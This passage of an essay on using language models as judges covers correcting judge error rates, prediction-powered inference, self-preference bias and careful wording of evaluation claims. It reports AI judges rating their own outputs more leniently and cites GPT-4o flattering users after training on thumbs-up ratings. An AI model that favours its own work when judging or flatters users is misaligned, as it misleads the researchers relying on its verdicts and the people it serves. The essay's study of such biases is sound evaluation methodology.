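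The same approach can test a whole rubric's pair accuracy. The researchers replace all six criteria with placebos, collect new verdicts and refit the weights on the training prompts. If the real criteria reach 68% on held-out rankings and the placebos reach 66%, the real criteria have added little. The placebos need to be chosen carefully. One that checks whether a response mentions a color could predict the rankings, because longer responses have more chances to mention a color and people may prefer longer responses.

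Placebos could easily do better than chance. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short letter sequences, without giving them any criterion. On four public collections of response pairs, the classifiers picked the preferred response 54.7% to 67.4% of the time. The highest figure was for MT-Bench, where the labels were people's votes. Chen and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on shuffled labels and checked that accuracy fell to about chance, which guards against mistakes such as leaking test data into training. A placebo study could include the same check.

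A judge can pass a placebo test and still misunderstand the criterion. For example, a judge that takes "states the main risk" to mean "contains a warning" will still pass because its verdicts will change when the researchers ask about a color instead. Catching that misreading would require edited responses or labels.

### Using labels to correct a rate

An imperfect judge can still help estimate how many responses meet a criterion if researchers have labels to correct its verdicts. The strict judge in the earlier invented example had a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95. It marked 29.5% of items as met, while people marked 70%.

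Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share that people would mark as met, and p the judge's rate. The judge's "met" verdicts include items it accepts correctly and items it accepts by mistake:

p = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity) · (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the strict judge, this gives (0.295 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.245 / 0.35 = 0.70, the true rate.

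Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's rate and its estimated error rates. They also point out that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. If a judge wrongly accepts 30% of unmet items and wrongly rejects 10% of met ones, the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

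A judge with the same error rates on two systems multiplies the true difference between them by the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. The strict judge would turn a true gap of 10 percentage points into 3.5. Dividing by 0.35 restores the gap but also magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates, so the correction is nearly useless when the denominator is close to zero.

The correction also fails when a judge finds no cases at all. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checked conversations with transaction agents for faults and reported none in one batch. When the reported rate is 0%, the formula gives zero or a negative number for any judge that does better than chance. The batch may contain no faults, or it may contain faults the judge can't recognize, and only human labels on that batch can distinguish the two.

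### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the labels is prediction-powered inference. Researchers take the average verdict on a large set of responses and add the average difference between label and verdict on a labeled sample:

estimate = mean verdict + mean (label − verdict)

Suppose people label 400 responses, and the strict judge errs at its usual rates. It wrongly rejects 168 responses and wrongly accepts 6, so the mean difference is (168 − 6) / 400 = 0.405. Adding this to 0.295 gives 0.70 again.

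*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the precision of both methods. The table applies its formulas to an invented case with a true rate of 0.70, where 10,000 responses have only a verdict and 400 others have both a verdict and a label.

| Standard error of the estimated rate | Sensitivity 0.40, specificity 0.95 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.95 |
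|---|---|---|
| The 400 labels alone | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.062 | 0.013 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.022 | 0.011 |

With the accurate judge, prediction-powered inference nearly halves the standard error. With the strict judge, ignoring 10,000 verdicts gives a more precise answer than using them. The variance of the estimate is

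p(1 − p) / 10,000 + (variance of label − verdict) / 400

Subtracting the strict judge's verdicts from the labels increases the variance from 0.210 to about 0.271.

The tuned version avoids this by multiplying the verdicts by a number chosen to minimize the variance. For the strict judge, the best multiplier is about 0.34. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 454 labels, so the 10,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 54 extra labels. For the accurate judge, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,600 labels.

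Prediction-powered inference works for any pattern of judge errors, as long as the labeled responses are a random sample of all the responses being evaluated. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity doesn't require a random sample, but it assumes the judge's error rates are the same on labeled responses as on unlabeled ones.

For example, suppose the labels come from an older set of weaker responses, of which only 30% meet the criterion, and the strict judge's error rates haven't changed. The judge marks 15.5% of the older set as met, so the mean difference between the labels and its verdicts is 0.145. Prediction-powered inference adds this to the judge's rate of 0.295 on the current responses and gives 0.44, far below the true 0.70. The sensitivity and specificity correction still gives 0.70, and Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But if researchers can label a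 random sample of the current responses, prediction-powered inference is safer because it doesn't assume that error rates carry over.

It can be hard to check whether a model judge's error rates on labeled examples carry over to the other cases it judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 (61 of 70) and its specificity was 0.968 (91 of 94). The study used these figures to correct similarity rates across 65,704 pairs. Some of these pairs came from two human reviewers, but the labeled sample included no such pairs. The paper describes the assumption that the error rates carry over to them as plausible but untested.

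### Errors that differ between systems

A judge can create a difference between two equally good systems if it makes more errors on one than on the other. In an invented example, both systems state the main risk in 70% of their responses, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for a blunt system and 0.80 for a tactful one, whose warnings it sometimes misses. The judge's rates are

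blunt: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66%

tactful: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 59%

The gap of 7 percentage points is entirely spurious. Correcting both systems with an average sensitivity of 0.85 widens it to 9.3 points, with 74.7% for the blunt system and 65.3% for the tactful one. Correcting each system with its own sensitivity returns both to 70%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much larger distortion in real data. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows what Fiedler would have concluded from Mistral Large's verdicts.

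| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma 3's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on those answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The shared correction therefore gave a high-confidence estimate that put the wrong model ahead. Tuned prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

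A check for different error rates can miss a difference that matters. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in the judges' performance included zero. Yet Gemma 3 was still 8.9 points behind after the shared correction with Mistral Large (interval −15.6 to −3.0).

Self-preference is one reason to expect such differences. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 models judged their own and one another's responses on single criteria. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. They divided each judge's error rate on its own responses by its rate on responses from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

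For criteria from the IFEval benchmark, which a program can check (such as "no commas"), 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On code tests from LiveCodeBench, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.15 (95% interval 16.57 to 24.58). GPT-5 was right on 97% of these verdicts overall, so its ratio compares two error rates that were probably both small.

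Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's mistakes were simply harder to spot. Its ratio stayed well above 1 in three of four difficulty groups. Favoritism could explain this, but a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may also misunderstand it the same way when judging it.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict. The reference was the majority verdict of five other models, so without human labels it isn't clear whether GPT-5 was too generous or the five models were too harsh. Self-preference was not universal, since both Llama 4 judges had ratios well below 1 (0.71 and 0.80). In Fiedler's biology data, Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma 3, a model from its own family.

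Researchers therefore can't assume the size or direction of the bias, and need labels from each system they compare. To detect a difference between sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.80 at two standard errors, they need about 100 responses from each system that meet the criterion, which takes about 143 labels per system if 70% of responses truly meet it. With 400 labels and 10,000 further verdicts per system, prediction-powered inference would remove the false 7-point gap on average, but the estimated gap would still have a standard error of 2.6 points.

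## How to word claims about criteria

Researchers can rarely run every test of a judge, and they may not have to test individual criteria at all if they only need to select good responses. They can still report their results accurately if they claim no more than they tested. Shortening "the judge marked 62% of responses as stating the main risk" to "62% of responses stated the main risk" turns a finding about the judge's marks into a claim about what the responses said, though the two sentences sound alike. The longer sentence would still be true if the judge were wrong about every response.

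### Six claims

The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. The example sentences refer to the invented study of practical advice, and some use invented results that would have required more data than the study had.

| Claim | Model sentence | Evidence it needs | Common overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge returned "met" for a share of responses | "The judge marked 62% of responses as stating the main risk." | The verdicts, with the judge's version and instructions | "62% of responses stated the main risk." |
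| The judge's verdicts repeat | "In five runs with the same instructions, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of responses." | Repeated runs, and reworded instructions if the claim covers wording | "The judge is accurate." |
| The score predicts rankings by a stated population | "On 100 held-out prompts, the score picked the response our raters preferred in 68% of pairs, compared with 63% for picking the longer one." | Held-out rankings and baselines | "Human rankings validate our criteria." |
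| The verdicts agree with human labels on a stated sample | "In a random sample of 400 responses, the judge marked 88% of those that renters said stated the main risk, and 9% of the rest." | Labels on that criterion from people who didn't see the verdicts | "The judge recognizes risks as well as people do." |
| The verdicts measure the named property | "For advice about renting, the verdicts measure whether a response states the main risk." | Labels, plus tests that rule out other explanations, such as edited responses | "Our judge measures risk awareness." |
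| People value that property | "Renters prefer advice that states the main risk to similar advice that doesn't." | Choices between responses that differ only in whether they state the risk | "The weight of 1.0 shows how much people value warnings." |

Predicting rankings and agreeing with human labels are independent, so their order in the table is arbitrary. In the earlier counterexamples, one judge did well only at predicting rankings and another only at matching labels. A paper with good evidence for one claim therefore needs separate evidence for the other.

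Researchers could test the claim about what people value without a judge. They could take some responses, delete the sentence that states the risk, and ask renters to choose between the original and edited versions.

Even a careful experiment of this kind shows what people choose, which may differ from what is good for them or what they would want on reflection. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, give the example of GPT-4o, which flattered people and fueled their anger because OpenAI had relied too heavily on thumbs-up ratings from users. The ratings reflected users' real preferences, but they didn't measure what OpenAI was aiming for.

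### The word "validated"

Authors use "validated" for nearly all of these claims, so readers can't tell from the word which claim the evidence supports. The word also suggests that validity is a permanent property of the judge. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, object that researchers often treat a judge as validated by earlier studies and use it on new tasks without checking it again.

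"Validated against" can also mislead because two measures can agree when both follow something else. Thomas and colleagues describe a measure of search-result relevance that agrees with people's clicks. The measure and the clicks may both respond to search terms in a result's title, in which case neither measures relevance. A verb that describes the test is safer. For example, a report can say that the score "predicted" rankings, that the verdicts "agreed with" labels, or that the verdicts "changed when" somebody deleted the warning.

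### Wording in three published papers

#### Small differences on a five-point scale

Prophet Arena is a benchmark in which language models forecast real events such as sports results. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rated the reasoning in the models' explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how well they extracted evidence from their sources. To check this judge, people rated 170 of the explanations on the same criteria without seeing Claude's ratings or knowing which model wrote each explanation.

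The average absolute difference between the human and model ratings was 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the criterion. More than 94% of human ratings were within one point of the model's. Yang and colleagues call the differences "strikingly low" for a scale from 1 to 5.

Whether the average difference between the judge's ratings and people's is low depends on how much the ratings vary, not on the length of the scale. Suppose people give 60% of explanations a 4 and the rest a 3. A judge that always answers 4, without reading anything, would differ from them by 0.40 points on average and always be within one point. These numbers are invented but may be close to the real ones. The judge's average rating for the use of sources was between 2.97 and 3.71 for each of 11 models, as one would expect if most ratings were 3s and 4s.

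Yang and colleagues don't report agreement corrected for chance, which would distinguish a good judge from one that always answers 4. In the main text they report that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.3, but in the appendix they report similar figures as variances. If the appendix is right, the standard deviation is 0.5 to 0.6.

None of this shows that the judge was bad. Random errors in individual ratings mostly cancel in an average, so the largest gap that Yang and colleagues emphasize, 0.95 points between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on combining evidence, could easily be real. But a tendency to favor one model wouldn't cancel, and the human check can't reveal one because it reports all the models together. The check supports a sentence such as "Claude Sonnet 4's ratings differed from people's by about 0.4 points on average". Saying that the judge can tell good reasoning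 from bad would require a comparison with a constant rating, or a correlation for each criterion.

#### A claim to support validity

In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on nine metrics, using a benchmark of financial questions that models answer by calling data tools. A program computed three of the metrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the other six from 1 to 5. Six annotators, who didn't know which model they were assessing, then gave their own ratings on three of Claude's six metrics. Cao and colleagues conclude that the results "support the validity of the rubric-based protocol".

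For those three metrics, the evidence is encouraging. The annotators rated 30 records of a model's work on each metric. A weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, measured the judge's agreement with the average of two annotators. It was 0.631 for the relevance of the tool calls, 0.857 for their logical order and 0.720 for the quality of the final answer. Cao and colleagues state right after the claim that the check covers only 90 ratings by the judge, three of the 13 models and three of the six judged metrics.

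The "protocol", however, includes all the metrics. The annotators did not check one of them, which rates how well a model uses the information it retrieves. Cao and colleagues report in their abstract that "all models struggle with information utilization and final answer quality", so half of this finding rests on unchecked ratings. That half may well be right, since a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also gave low ratings on this metric. The highest average it gave any model was 2.84, compared with 3.23 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. But "struggle" is an absolute description, and Cao and colleagues advise readers to use the scores to compare models, not as absolute quantities.

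Two other claims go further than the design allows. One is Cao and colleagues' statement that every annotator put the three models in the same order. Each annotator rated only one model, and a model rated by a strict pair of annotators would look worse. On answer quality, one annotator gave GPT-5.4 an average of 2.40, while another gave the supposedly weaker Qwen3.5-397B an average of 2.90.

They also report "no sign of self-enhancement bias", because the DeepSeek judge did not promote a DeepSeek model. This doesn't test the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was one of the 13 models and rated its own work. It came second overall by its own ratings (0.750, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.737) and third by DeepSeek's (0.731, behind GPT-5.4 at 0.734). The change is too small to show self-preference, but it isn't evidence against it either.

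The description of the benchmark as "800 expert-annotated trajectories" would also be more precise if it said "expert-reviewed", because the experts did not write the records. Three language models wrote candidate records, a judge selected one for each question, and four finance experts reviewed the selections and flagged errors for a model to correct.

The study supports narrower claims, such as "on 30 records from three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of logical order agreed closely with the average of two annotators". It supports similar claims for relevance and answer quality, where agreement was somewhat weaker.

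#### A property named after a tendency

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether models warn people against inferring causes from correlations. Okumura gave four models the same statistics about companies that adopt AI, either in an academic setting or with a request for practical advice. Okumura defines "Causal Caution" as acknowledging that the evidence is insufficient for a causal claim, naming a specific problem such as a missing control group, and proposing further checks.

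In the 480 trials, 91.7% to 100.0% of each model's responses maintained this caution in the academic setting, but only 6.7% to 18.3% did when the user wanted advice. The abstract doesn't say who or what applied the rubric, although the keywords include "LLM-as-a-Judge". A reader who takes the rates as facts about the responses therefore can't tell whether to ask about the judge's errors. It would be more careful to name the judge and write that it "marked" those shares of responses as cautious.

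Okumura explains that "capability" and "suppression" describe patterns in the models' output, not their internal states. The drop looks too large for modest judge errors to explain, unless the judge reads advice quite differently from academic discussion.

The cause of the drop is less certain. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", the rates rose to between 71.4% and 100.0%. This is good evidence that the models could produce the warnings when prompted. But "suppression" suggests that something held the warnings back, and we would expect the same result if the models had simply answered the question they were asked. In the introduction, Okumura writes that the drop reflects suppression "at least in part", but the abstract omits this qualification and says that the findings "indicate" a change in expression rather than a limit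 on capability.

### Rewriting an abstract

The table gives an invented abstract for the study of practical advice, with a more accurate version of each sentence.

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| We measure the quality of practical advice on six criteria. | We score practical advice by combining a language model's verdicts on six written criteria. |
| Of 1,200 responses, 62% satisfied the criterion "states the main risk". | The judge marked 62% of 1,200 responses as stating the main risk, and nobody checked these verdicts. |
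| Responses that satisfied the criterion ranked higher. | Responses the judge marked as satisfying this criterion ranked higher on average than other responses to the same prompts. |
| Our rubric was validated against human rankings, with an accuracy of 68%. | On 100 held-out prompts, the score picked the response that one of our three raters preferred in 68% of pairs (95% interval 63% to 73%), compared with 67% for the same judge without the rubric and 63% for choosing the longer response. |
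| The weights show that people care most about getting an answer to their question and hearing the main risk. | Verdicts on "answers the question asked" and "states the main risk" received the largest weights, but errors in the verdicts could have changed this order. |
| Our method can replace human evaluation of advice. | The score predicts these raters' preferences better than chance, but we can't tell whether the criteria improve on the judge's own choices. |

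A real abstract would also name the judge and its version in the first sentence.

The sentence about validation changes the most. The original doesn't define the 68%, so a reader could take it for the share of correct verdicts. The new version states what the score predicted, for whom, and how well simpler methods did. It limits the claim to "our three raters" because the same three people supplied the rankings used to fit the weights.

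With the baselines included, the abstract no longer presents a successful new method, although both versions describe the same data.

More evidence would allow stronger sentences. Suppose the researchers collected the labels in the table of claims, where the judge marked 88% of the responses that stated the risk and 9% of the rest. They could then apply the sensitivity and specificity correction to the 62%:

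(0.62 − 0.09) / (0.88 − 0.09) = 0.67

The second sentence could now be about the responses: "By the standard of renters' labels, an estimated 67% of responses stated the main risk." The estimate would also need an interval.

### What the methods and limitations sections should state

*LLJ Cards* provides a checklist of 45 questions for studies that use language models as judges. Its five cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues based the questions on a review of earlier research, not on an experiment testing whether the cards improve papers. Thomas and colleagues offer broader principles for evaluating search systems, such as defining the property first and examining individual results by hand.

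For a study that combines verdicts into a score and checks it against rankings, the methods section should state:

- What each criterion means, with clear examples and a rule for borderline cases. Thomas and colleagues want a definition that an independent researcher could apply consistently, and they find it often helps to start with examples of bad responses.
- Which judge produced the verdicts. This includes the model's version, the date of access, the settings, the full instructions, the permitted answers and what happened to answers that a program couldn't read.
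- Which other judges, instructions and criteria the researchers tried, on what data, and whether they changed any criteria after seeing the results.
- Who the human raters were, how many there were, what they knew about the subject, what question they answered and how often they agreed.
- How many prompts, responses and pairs each figure covers, and what the researchers held out. Thomas and colleagues report that experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing gave results that differed by 20% depending on whether they averaged over interactions, sessions or people.
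- How well simple baselines did on the same data.

The limitations section should state:

- Which of the six claims the study supports for each criterion. "We have labels for two of the six criteria" tells a reader more than a general warning that judges can make mistakes.
- The conditions under which somebody has checked the judge, including the types of prompt, the systems that wrote the responses and the people who labeled them. Thomas and colleagues call this the valid operating range, and they also ask for known conditions in which the results become misleading.
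- What the criteria leave out, and whose idea of a good response they reflect.
- What could go wrong if somebody acts on an incorrect score. A wrong verdict about a rental deposit matters more than one about a film.
- When the check will be out of date, for instance because the company behind the judge has updated the model or newer assistants write longer responses.

Chehbouni and colleagues say explicitly that agreement with a reference measure is only one aspect of validity. Even so, researchers could fill in every card and still overstate their results. For example, they could answer "yes" to the question "Are you assessing the validity of the scores?" when they had only compared their score with rankings. The answer is more useful if it specifies whether people labeled the criteria or ranked the responses.

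The checklist could also give false confidence. Thomas and colleagues describe a study by Alaofi and others in which language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The overall results looked reasonable, and only a close look at the disagreements showed that simple keyword matches were leading to wrong judgments. Authors should therefore publish some cases where the judge and people disagreed, because readers may notice a pattern that doesn't show up in the averages.

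### Keeping the wording short

One objection is that this wording makes papers tedious. The rewritten abstract is about twice as long as the original, and readers would tire of seeing "responses the judge marked as stating the main risk" repeated throughout a paper.

In the body of a paper, authors can define a short form once: "We call a response *risk-marked* if the judge returned 'met' for 'states the main risk'." They can then write "risk-marked responses ranked higher" without repeating the definition. A slightly awkward term works better than an ordinary word such as "cautious", because readers tend to forget the special definition of a word they already know.

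Thomas and colleagues used "superhuman" for a judge that matched searchers' own labels more often than other human judges did. That result is impressive but much narrower than most people would guess from the word.

The title, abstract and tables need the full wording, because a definition in the body doesn't help people who read only one of those parts. Okumura's title states that helpfulness "overrides" caution, but the abstract says only that helpfulness-oriented patterns "may suppress" it. The third chapter explains that such terms describe output alone. Someone who sees only the title in a list of references gets the strongest version of the claim without the qualifications.

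Captions matter for the same reason, since people often copy tables into slides and other papers. Yang and colleagues caption their table of reasoning scores "LLM performance on reasoning evaluation criteria across dataset events" and name the judge only in an appendix. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is also one of the five models in the table, so it rated its own reasoning. It came fourth, which doesn't suggest much favoritism, but readers should be able to consider the possibility. They could if the caption were "Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of five models' reasoning, including its own", which is about as long as the original.
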